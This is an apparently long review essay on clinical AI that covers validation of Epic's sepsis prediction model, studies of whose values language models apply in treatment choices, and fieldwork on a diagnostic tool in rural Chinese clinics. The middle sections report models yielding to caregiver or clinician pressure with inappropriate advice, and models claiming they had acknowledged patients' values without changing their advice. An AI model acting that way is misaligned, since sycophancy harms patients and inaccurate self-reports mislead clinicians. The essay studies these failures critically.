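*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, well below the developer's own figures. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the hospitalisations it flagged involved sepsis. Of the 6,971 flagged hospitalisations, 183 (about one in 38) involved a patient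 with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

Results in emergency care were no better. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer et al., 2024) evaluated the model in two county emergency departments in Houston. The model had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6% within a six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then examined how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made after clinicians had acted. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the same Michigan centre from 2018 to 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In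 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers kept the alert threshold at 6 and changed only which predictions counted.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

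The model looks strong in the first row but ranks patients no better than chance in the last. Only the last row covers the period when clinicians could have learned something from the model that they had not already suspected.

Kamran and colleagues compare the PPV of 5% with a suggested target of 60%. That target seems too strict for sepsis. Under the threshold rule, a user needs a PPV of 60% only if a needless response does one and a half times as much harm as a correct response does good. The harm could be that large if false alarms cause alert fatigue, but a much lower PPV would be enough for most users. But an alert with a PPV of 5% is worth acting on only if the user thinks the benefit of a correct response is at least 19 times the harm of a needless one.

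### How a model repeats clinicians' suspicions

A doctor who notices that a patient looks unwell orders a blood culture and a lactate test, and the orders are recorded in the EHR. In past patients' records, such orders are much more common among those who turned out to have sepsis, so a model trained on those records gives them weight in its risk score. When another doctor orders the same tests, the score rises and the software alerts that doctor.

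A model can score well with very little information about the patient. Suppose doctors order a culture for 70% of the patients who will develop sepsis and for 10% of the others. A model whose only input was whether a doctor had ordered a culture would have an AUC of 0.80, even without data on pulse, temperature or blood pressure. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs partly reveal the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

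The Michigan results fit this explanation. Accuracy fell most when Kamran and colleagues excluded predictions made after the blood culture order (AUC 0.53), and hardly at all when they excluded those made after the fluid order (AUC 0.61). Doctors often order a culture because they strongly suspect sepsis, whereas fewer than a third of patients with sepsis had an order for fluids.

Some of the decline occurs simply because the record contains less information early in a hospital stay. To estimate how much, the researchers built a basic model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they restricted it to the period before the first order, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The lack of early data may therefore explain more than half of Epic's drop. The rest is probably due to the Epic model's use of clinicians' actions,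 including antibiotics, as inputs.

The training target made the problem worse. According to MedCity News (2021), Epic trained the first version of its sepsis model on billing codes and defined sepsis onset as the time the clinician intervened. A model with that target learns to predict when clinicians will act, and their own orders are strong predictors of that.

### Epic's replies

Epic disputed the 2021 findings, objecting that the researchers had used a low alert threshold (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*). Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms. Aquino's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (CAP Today, 2019) reports Epic's own figures, in which PPV was 16% at a threshold of 4% and 50% at a threshold of 40%.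 But a higher threshold would also have missed even more than the two-thirds of cases missed at Michigan's.

Part of the dispute was about what counts as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the 2021 researchers, said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Both sides could therefore be reporting their results correctly.

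When Kamran's study appeared, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients. This is a fair point, since an alert that only repeats a doctor's suspicion might still speed up treatment by bringing in a nurse or opening a set of standard orders. The evidence for such benefits comes mainly from comparing outcomes before and after installation. For instance, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) reports inpatient mortality of 1.21% after one health system made the score visible, against an expected 1.82%, though other changes over the same months could have contributed.

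### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model and is trained on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the original. The findings about the first version therefore still apply to what many clinicians see, though not to Epic's best product.

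The new definition, Sepsis-3, requires both a suspected infection, which the software detects from a culture and antibiotics, and signs of organ failure. In 2025, Currey and Tarabichi tested the revised model under this definition in an emergency department and found an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The updated model outperformed the old one at every site and every threshold. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested a version without local retraining on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in Boston. The table shows both sets of results at a score cutoff that caught about 60% of the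 cases included in the analysis.

| Health system | Share with sepsis | AUC | Score needed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |
| Tufts Medicine | 3.3% | 0.86 | 25 | 14.5% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Under the threshold rule, the nurse who acts when the risk of sepsis is above 10% could use the alert at all five systems. The physician who acts above 20% could clearly benefit only in Oregon and at Emory.

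The 60% sensitivity is also somewhat inflated. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there to about 42%. How much this matters at a hospital depends on how quickly it can draw and process blood.

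*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covered 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, which had retrained the model locally. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, flagged 21% of all encounters and had a PPV of 11.4%. The original model at Michigan had caught 33%, flagged 18% and had a PPV of 12%. The comparison is rough because the hospitals and sepsis definitions differ, but it suggests that a model can catch far more sepsis cases while clinicians still receive about eight false alerts for every true one.

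The AUC also depended on the definition of sepsis. It was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition used for American hospital quality reports and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. Decision-curve analysis showed a net benefit only at low thresholds, which give false alarms little weight.

The revised model seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03, and the median warning time for correct alerts was 1.4 to 7.1 hours. Dutta and colleagues found little or no decline before orders for cultures or antibiotics, and they conclude that performance did not degrade significantly. But before the first lactate order, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This drop matters because lactate was the most common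 first order in Kamran's study, although 0.75 is still far better than the original model's 0.47.

An alert can come before the formal onset of sepsis but after clinicians would have started treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Mass General Brigham, the median alert came 3.4 hours before that point. Clinicians probably suspect sepsis sooner when reading a survey case than when busy on a ward, so the real gap may be smaller.

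### Counting patients or counting alerts

Most of these figures are based on one prediction per hospital stay, the highest score. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff have to deal with each alert as it comes. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the results both ways.

The analysis by patient used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay if the patient never developed it. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. The method relied on hindsight, because nobody on the ward knows when those eight hours have started. It did not count an alert that came two days too early if the patient later developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis usually went home within hours, so they had less time to trigger a false alarm.

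In the second analysis, the researchers checked at each hour of a stay whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62 and PPV to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong, Currey and colleagues similarly found that staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours, but only four to eight to find one that began at any time during the stay.

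A hospital should count patients if it uses the score once, to put a patient on a watch list, and count alerts if it expects someone to go to the bedside after each one.

### Local thresholds and silent trials

The variation between sites is the main argument for setting thresholds locally. Epic suggested a score of 25 as a starting point for evaluating the revised model. At Michigan, that threshold would catch fewer than 60% of cases, because catching 60% required a threshold of 14. At Emory, it would catch more than 60%, but with more false alarms than a threshold of 37. Dutta and colleagues also note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, so a hospital that wants to alert at a risk of 10% or 20% must first work out which scores match those risks in its own patients.

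A score's best threshold and its accuracy can also vary within a hospital. At Mass General Brigham, the best-balanced threshold was a score of 9 for all encounters but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. For predictions eight hours ahead, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is seriously ill and the sickest are harder to pick out. Some hospitals adjusted for such differences early on. In 2019, Aquino described one that sent alerts at 6% in the emergency department and 8% in inpatient rooms. The threshold rule also supports a lower threshold for the person who makes a quick check than for the person who orders treatment.

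Local testing also matters for accuracy. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the original model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other conditions.

Hospitals can do this testing with a silent trial, in which the model scores real patients but nobody on the ward sees the results. Mass General Brigham and Tufts both ran one. The Tufts trial took only eleven weeks and included more than 1,000 cases of sepsis.

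Hiding the alerts from clinicians during a study also avoids a circular result. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as infected only if a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics. If a visible alert prompts a doctor to order both, it helps create the case it predicted, and the model looks more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, because they could not switch off the alerts that their four health systems relied on for patient care. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version was introduced, which suggests the effect was small.

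### Suppressing alerts

Hospitals can also reduce the burden by muting further alerts for some hours after the first. In a simulation by Wong, Currey and colleagues, an eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alerts, but PPV remained low.

Muting repeat alerts can also hide the ones that signal real sepsis. When Tuttle and colleagues added an eight-hour pause after each alert to their hour-by-hour analysis, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Their explanation is that patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger false alarms earlier in their stay. Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold at two in the afternoon, and a nurse checks and finds nothing wrong. If the patient becomes septic at seven, the software can't send another alert until ten. The drop in AUC may overstate the harm, because it doesn't reflect any benefit from a first alert that led the nurse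 to watch the patient more closely.

A more selective approach suppresses alerts about patients whose treatment has already begun. On the imaginary ward, this would remove the 24 redundant alerts and leave 111, of which 16 would be new and correct. The share of useful alerts would rise only from 12% to 14%, because most of the alerts are false alarms.

### What hospital records cannot show

Records are least informative about the patients an alert could help most. A patient with sepsis who never receives a culture or antibiotics doesn't meet the Sepsis-3 definition, so the analysis counts them as not having sepsis and treats any alert about them as a false alarm.

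The time of an order is also an imperfect measure of when a clinician first suspected sepsis. A doctor may have suspected it for an hour before ordering a test, which makes the model look more useful than it was. Or the doctor may have ordered a lactate test as routine, which makes the model look less useful than it was.

The records also don't show why staff ignored an alert. A dismissed alert looks much the same in the log whether the nurse had already called a doctor, judged the warning wrong, was busy with another patient or had stopped reading such messages. A different threshold might reduce mistaken warnings, but it wouldn't help a nurse who has no time to respond. Zhang and colleagues had to ask clinicians why they had abandoned the Epic module.

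## Whose values language models apply in clinical choices

Under the threshold rule for alerts, each user weighs a needless response against a missed case. A language model's treatment recommendation already contains a similar trade-off, which the user usually can't see.

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-year-old boy who has always been at the 10th percentile for height. His growth hormone peaked at 8 in a stimulation test, which is below normal in the United States but normal in many other countries. Two years of daily injections might add 2 cm, or nothing. Decision analysis separates the probability of each outcome from its utility, which is how much someone values it. Suppose everyone agrees that the injections have a 40% chance of adding 2 cm. If the boy values the extra height at 10 units and the burden of the injections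 at 3, he expects to gain 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1 unit. If his doctor assigns the same burden but values the height at only 5, the doctor expects a loss of 1 unit. Better data on growth hormone would not settle their disagreement, and the parents, the insurer and the drug maker may each value the outcomes differently.

Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 this case and told it to act as the endocrinologist, the insurer or the parents. As the endocrinologist, it recommended treatment, and as the insurer, it gave a scientific rationale for refusing to pay, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025). Whoever writes the instructions can therefore choose the perspective. If nobody specifies one, the model's default depends on its training, including who rated its answers. About 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model.

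Hospitals and insurers have reasons to use this flexibility. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a trade-press article, gives the example of a 60-year-old man with back pain, for whom a scan and waiting are both medically defensible. A system shaped by a hospital that earns money from each procedure recommends the scan, and one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting.

### Agreement with one physician

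Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could adopt a particular doctor's priorities. GPT-4o wrote 1,800 short patient descriptions, and Kohane drew 200 random pairs from them. For each pair, he decided which patient should get the only available appointment. Three models then decided the same cases, three times each. Kohane measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

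The models' kappas were only 0.17 to 0.23, and 0.01 to 0.11 on the pairs marked as hard. Kohane then showed each model 100 of his decisions on other pairs and repeated the test. He summarised the effect with the Alignment Compliance Index (ACI):

ACI = (C_after − C_before) + λ(P_after − P_before)

C is the average agreement with the physician, P is the average agreement between a model's own runs, and λ sets the importance of consistency. Kohane set λ to 1.

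| Model | Agreement with Kohane, before and after | Agreement between runs, before and after | ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17, 0.26 | −0.14, 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23, 0.14 | 0.26, 0.01 | −0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17, 0.05 | 0.09, −0.16 | −0.37 |

The examples helped one model and made the other two worse. A single ACI figure can mislead because it adds two different measures together. In another test, Kohane told the models to favour the patient who stood to gain more quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by their quality). GPT-4o's answers became identical across runs and its agreement with Kohane fell from 0.17 to 0.09, yet its ACI of 1.07 was the highest in the study. A hospital would need to see both parts of the index, since a model can become more consistent while moving away from the hospital's priorities.

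Kohane also changed the priorities. Claude had matched his choices perfectly on 20 pairs of patients from groups of clearly different severity. When he decided that anyone with eye pain should go first, Claude's agreement with him, measured by kappa, was 0.31, and examples of the new rule did not raise it. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.25 to 0.17 after it received the examples.

These models are now two years old, so the results provide little evidence about current ones. The low scores are also hard to interpret because no second physician judged the pairs. Two physicians might have agreed with each other no better than the models agreed with Kohane.

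### Inferring priorities from choices

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, first posted in May 2026, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues supplied the missing comparison between language models' priorities and doctors'. They wrote 50 dilemmas with the help of a language model, and physicians reviewed every candidate case and rejected more than half. Each dilemma offers two medically reasonable options that favour different principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. In one case, the choice is whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or let the patient leave. The hold promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

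Twelve models answered each case ten times, and 25 American physicians answered once. The researchers scored each option +1 for a principle it promotes, −1 for one it violates and 0 otherwise. They then fitted this equation to each decision-maker's choices:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

Here p is the share of answers that favour the first option, each Δ is the difference between the two options' scores on a principle, and each w is the weight the decision-maker seems to give that principle. A model that often chooses options like the involuntary hold gets higher weights for beneficence and nonmaleficence. A final step converts the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

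In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the physicians' votes. The typical model, by contrast, gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and it was no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. Most models mentioned principles on both sides before making a recommendation, so their explanations could easily make the choice seem more open than it was.

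Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range of the individual physicians. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy a share of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. OpenAI, which makes GPT 5.2, partly funded the study.

Being within the physicians' range is a fairly weak result because the range is wide, and some of that width is probably noise, since each physician's profile is based on 50 yes-or-no choices. The profiles also depend on who scored the options. When other physicians rescored the options, the models closest to and furthest from the panel stayed largely the same, but only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle and only two ranked all four principles in the same order.

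Chandak and colleagues worry that a hospital that uses one model will give every patient the advice of the same opinionated doctor. Patients can now seek a second opinion from a doctor who may weigh the options differently. But whether advice changes with what the patient wants matters more than whether it varies between doctors, because a patient who happens to see a cautious doctor may not want cautious care.

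### When the patient states a preference

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, March 2026) measured how much language models change their clinical recommendations when a patient's values are stated. Basu took two cases from the records of patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. One patient was receiving chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. He made 13 versions of each case. Twelve each included a different patient statement, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life, and one noted that the patient had stated no preference. Four models answered all 26 versions and rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5. Sensitivity was the change in that rating from the no-preference version, divided by 4, the largest possible change.

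Average sensitivity ranged from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, or about 0.5 to 1.1 points. Basu describes this as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but his formula gives 13% to 27%. Eight of the statements should have shifted the advice in a particular direction. DeepSeek-R1's advice shifted in the expected direction for all eight, GPT-5.2's and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's for six each, and Gemini's for five. Yet every usable answer included the model's report that it had acknowledged the patient's values.

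The gap between acknowledging a preference and acting on it is probably real, but this study can't show how large it is. The models were told to take preferences into account and then to mark "true" or "false" for whether they had, so a perfect score means little. The models themselves rated how aggressive the treatment was, and no clinician checked their ratings. Four of the 12 statements, such as a wish to hear all the options, gave no reason to change how aggressive the treatment was, so including them lowers the average change. The study also didn't establish how much a good doctor's advice would have changed, and a patient who wants the safest option may already be getting it.

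Chandak and colleagues offer some independent support. When they reversed the ethical content of the key sentences in their dilemmas, three leading models changed their choice only 23% of the time, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the same question. Some of the unchanged answers may have been right, since a patient's wishes are only one consideration in a dilemma.

Patients who state no preference get different advice depending on the model. For these patients, GPT-5.2's average rating was 3.5, while Claude's and Gemini's was 2.0. Basu also tried six changes to GPT-5.2's instructions. Asking it to list the patient's values first slightly reduced its sensitivity. Asking it to score each treatment against those values moved its advice in the right direction for one more of the eight statements, which could be chance.

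### A stated wish and the goal behind it

A model can also follow a user's preferences too readily. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, October 2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with its user at the expense of accuracy or good care. The study used 450 cases, based on clinical guidelines and reference works, in which someone asks for advice about a child, an elderly parent or an animal. Each case has a recommended action and an inferior one. A second language model played the caregiver for up to five turns, either asking neutral questions or pressing for the inferior action. The table includes only cases in which the model first answered the neutral question appropriately, and shows how often its advice became inappropriate by the fifth turn.

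| Model | Neutral questions | Caregiver wants the inferior action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7% of first responses to a caregiver who wanted the inferior action, rising to 42% after a single follow-up. Tests that stop after one answer would therefore miss most of these failures. In one conversation, a parent asked for an acid-suppressing drug for a baby who was spitting up, and the model offered it while still listing the clinical objections. The drug was unnecessary and did not serve the parent's goal, which was presumably a healthy baby.

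The percentages may be too high, because a language model judged the answers. Two medical trainees reviewed a sample of the conversations. In the part of the sample that allowed a comparison, pressure raised the failure rate by 20 and 17 percentage points according to the trainees' ratings, and by 47 points according to the judging model's ratings.

Basu counts a shift towards the stated preference as a success, while Mishra and colleagues count it as a failure. Both can be right, because the preferences differ in kind. Most of the preferences in Basu's study are about goals, such as a longer or more comfortable life, and patients are the best judges of those. A request for acid suppression is about how to reach a goal, and the evidence can show that the treatment won't work. A good adviser would let patients' goals guide the choice between reasonable treatments, and respond to a request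 for a particular treatment by asking what the person hopes to achieve.

Some cases are less clear-cut. GPT-5.6 Sol failed most often, 65% of the time, when the caregiver cited practical difficulties along with the request. Those difficulties can be real, and a family may do better with a weaker treatment it can keep up than with a stronger one it will abandon.

A competent adult can refuse recommended care, but an adult child's preference does not have the same authority over a parent's treatment. In 112 cases about older adults, pressure from the patient raised the models' failure rate by 35 percentage points, and pressure from the adult child raised it by 33, a difference that could easily be chance. The models asked what the parent wanted, or advised the caregiver to check, in only 13% of the responses where the advice first became inappropriate. In the adult children's cases, an instruction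 to put the patient's care first reduced Claude's failures from 57% to 42%.

Clinicians can apply the same pressure. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026), a study of four models in dementia care, warns that staff may receive advice that reflects their own assumptions. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested 20 model configurations on ten patient records with increasingly forceful messages, the last of which ordered the model to withdraw its disagreement. Larger models resisted better, but even GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 sometimes gave in. A model that gives in is of little use for catching a confident doctor's mistakes.

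### Local values, labels and written rules

One proposed remedy is an international study of how professionals and the public make clinical choices and how they think such choices should be made (Kohane, 2025, *The Human Values Project*). The study would compare models with communities in places such as rural India and Chinese and American cities, and test whether developers can adjust the models to local values. It would include many people, rather than the single physician in Kohane's triage study, and show where they disagree, but developers would still have to decide how to handle those disagreements. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that training a model on average preferences erases legitimate differences between groups.

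*The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, a 2026 proposal in the journal *NEJM AI*, recommends a "Values In the Model" label for each tool. According to *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, developers would disclose whether they had tuned the tool towards goals such as more procedures or lower costs. Independent tests would show whether it favours aggressive treatment or patients' autonomy, and how often it agrees with the majority of patients, clinicians or insurers. In a case from the proposal, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses supplements, and the team must decide whether to feed her by tube against her will. Clinicians split 47% to 53%, and 14 language models also disagreed.

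A label could help a hospital avoid a tool with an insurer's priorities, but current measurements may not be good enough to fill one in. The order of a model's principles changed when different physicians scored the dilemmas. GPT-5.2 rated its advice 4 for aggressiveness in Basu's heart case and 3 in his cancer case, so one label per model might be too crude. A hospital can also change a tool's leanings with a new instruction, as the growth hormone example shows, and the label would then no longer describe the tool in use. Averages can also hide differences. Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) found in *What do LLMs value?* that newer models agreed well overall with an expert index of blood sugar control, but sometimes weighed mildly low and mildly high readings differently.

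Others want developers to write the values down before training. In *Alignment Plausibility*, Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) propose a "clinical constitution" written with health professions and patients, mainly for mental health support. They argue that general commitments to wellbeing are too vague. A more useful rule would, for instance, tell the model not to offer reassurance that helps an anxious person keep avoiding what they fear. Written rules at least give clinicians something specific to dispute. But Williams and colleagues accept that training can distort the rules, because other models often judge whether an answer follows them, and those judgements are a proxy, much like the labels in risk models. They also want the constitution to allow for different cultures and schools of therapy, which leaves some conflicts unresolved.

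None of these remedies settles whose values should prevail. When a choice between reasonable treatments mainly affects one patient, that patient's values have the strongest claim, and a tool should ask about them. Patients' values can't settle who gets the last appointment in Kohane's example, because both patients may want it. Yu and colleagues note that no method can simply merge the utilities of competing parties, so a hospital or health system has to choose a rule and defend it to the people it affects. Disclosing the rule makes it easier to challenge, but a patient with only one hospital nearby may have no practical way to reject it.

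### What tests without clinicians miss

In all of these tests, the researchers supplied the facts of the case, whereas real users have to decide what to tell the model. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomised study by Bean and colleagues in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but did far worse when members of the public supplied the information, partly because they left some of it out. Clinicians would probably do better, but a nurse with a full waiting room might not type in what a patient said about side effects.

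The dilemmas also leave out much of what clinicians do when values conflict. In practice, a doctor in the anorexia case might call the family, ask a psychiatrist to see the patient, or try again the next day. Chandak and colleagues excluded these options so that they could compare answers.

The tests also don't show how much a model's leanings affect care. A doctor who knows the patient may ignore unsuitable advice, while a tired one may accept it, and a hospital's rules or an insurer's refusal may override either doctor's decision. To measure the effect, researchers would need to watch clinicians use the advice with real patients, or compare their decisions with and without it, as some have begun to do with a language model in Kenyan clinics.

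## Observation in clinics in rural China and Thailand

Around 2019, two research teams watched clinicians use AI tools with real patients in places where doctors are scarce. In rural Beijing, Wang and colleagues studied a diagnostic system called Brilliant Doctor. In Thailand, a Google team studied the company's own program for detecting diabetic eye disease. Unlike the researchers who tested language models on vignettes, these teams could see how, and how often, the facts of a case reached the tool.

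### The clinics in Pinggu

China sorts its hospitals and clinics into three tiers. First-tier clinics, the lowest, provide basic services such as first aid and repeat prescriptions, and rural residents must visit one before they can go to a higher-tier hospital. Pinggu has 18 of these clinics and two general hospitals for more than 400,000 people. A government agency decided to introduce Brilliant Doctor, and all 18 clinics received it in early 2019.

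About six months later, Wang and colleagues asked all 18 clinics for permission to visit, and six agreed. The researchers spent ten days there, four to six hours a day, watching doctors work and asking them about their actions after they finished a task. They also interviewed 22 clinicians for 40 minutes to an hour each: 11 physicians, seven surgeons and four practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine. The researchers had no ties to the developer or the agency. But the clinics volunteered and their presidents helped recruit participants, so the sample may lean towards people who were content with the system or reluctant to criticise it.

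### Typing in and clicking through

When a clinician opens a patient's record, Brilliant Doctor appears in a window to the right of the EHR. It lists possible diagnoses, each with a confidence score, and below them suggests laboratory tests, treatments and medicines. For one patient, the first two diagnoses were heart attack, at 54.44%, and gastritis, at 2.69%.

The system has two modes. In the first, which Wang and colleagues call "Type-In", the doctor writes symptoms and history into the record as usual, and the software reads the text and keeps updating its list. In the second, "Click-Through", the doctor answers about 50 screening questions on a series of pages, covering symptoms, medical history, diet and emotional state. The doctor then chooses one of the suggested diagnoses, and the software writes the notes.

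Clinicians rarely used Click-Through. It took at least ten minutes, although it was meant to save time by sparing them the writing. One physician gave up after a couple of attempts. He usually skipped questions that made no sense to him or that doctors there don't normally ask, such as whether the patient was married, but he had to mark each one "Not applicable" to reach the next page. He also felt that the system was designed to replace doctors. Others said they preferred reasoning from their own experience to following a fixed sequence.

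### The textbook consultation and the actual one

The clinicians thought Brilliant Doctor was built for a "textbook" consultation, which they agreed was more rigorous than their own. The textbook consultation has six steps, each taking a few minutes.

| Step | Textbook consultation | What the doctors did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask about symptoms | Talk to the patient first | Talked and typed at once |
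| 2. Record symptoms and history | Answer the screening questions | Typed the main complaint and skipped most of the history |
| 3. Make a diagnosis | Consider the system's list | Decided by the time they had typed the symptoms |
| 4. Record the diagnosis | Enter it as a separate step | Went on typing without a pause |
| 5. Choose tests and treatment | Consider the system's suggestions | Stopped typing to discuss the options with the patient |
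| 6. Record the plan | Click a suggestion to fill in the text | Entered it in the record |
| Total time | At least 10 minutes | About 2 to 4 minutes |

Type-In adds almost no work to the faster consultation, but the software can't suggest anything until the doctor has typed in the symptoms. By then the doctor has already reached a diagnosis, so the advice comes too late to inform it, as the sepsis alerts did.

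One participant said a doctor typically sees 75 patients a day. At ten minutes each, that would take twelve and a half hours. The figure may describe a busy period, since another comment in the study links it to the end of the year, when the clinics get the most visits. Textbook consultations with half as many patients would still take more than six hours.

Several anxious patients also often waited in the consulting room and constantly interrupted the doctor with questions during other patients' consultations. The clinics were short of nurses, who would normally take temperatures, measure blood pressure and record medical histories, so the records often lacked information the software needed. Missing information makes the software's suggestions less accurate, which gives doctors another reason to ignore them.

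### What most visits were for

According to the participants, about 80% of patients came either to renew a prescription for a chronic disease or to get a referral to a higher-tier hospital. Neither kind of visit needs a detailed diagnosis each time, though the doctor still has to complete the record. For a refill, doctors opened an EHR template they had written themselves and finished in about two minutes, but Brilliant Doctor still prompted them for the medical history.

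Judging by these figures, the queue was probably a bigger obstacle than the total workload. Suppose a doctor sees 75 patients in an eight-hour day and spends two minutes on each of the 60 who need only a refill or a referral. That leaves six hours for the other 15, or 24 minutes each, which is enough time to use Click-Through. But patients arrive without appointments, so a doctor who spends ten minutes on a puzzling case keeps patients with simple requests waiting.

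Wang and colleagues therefore propose a self-service system at the entrance that would send people who need a refill straight to the pharmacy. One participant suggested something similar, an AI receptionist that would ask screening questions and direct patients to the right department. This approach might help the difficult cases more than a faster diagnostic tool would, but it would also remove conversations with a doctor that patients may value. A surgeon said some patients mainly want to see a doctor and talk, and that the conversation can help more than the medicine.

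### Advice the clinics could not follow

The clinics could do blood tests, urine tests and electrocardiograms, but little else. One doctor described an older patient with a history of bronchitis who had recently had flu and was now short of breath. Pneumonia and emphysema were both possible, and a CT scan would help tell them apart. Brilliant Doctor could recommend the scan, but the clinic had no scanner, so the doctor would send the patient to a larger hospital with or without the advice.

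A correct diagnosis could also be unusable, because regulations allow first-tier clinics to diagnose only certain conditions. A doctor who suspects hypertension can record high blood pressure that needs further examination, but is not allowed to enter "hypertension" as the diagnosis.

The regulations also limit which medicines the clinics can stock. Brilliant Doctor had no link to the pharmacy's system, so it recommended medicines the clinic didn't have and left out some that were in stock. It also had no proper link to the laboratory, so it lacked test results that might have improved its suggestions, and doctors couldn't order a suggested test by clicking on it.

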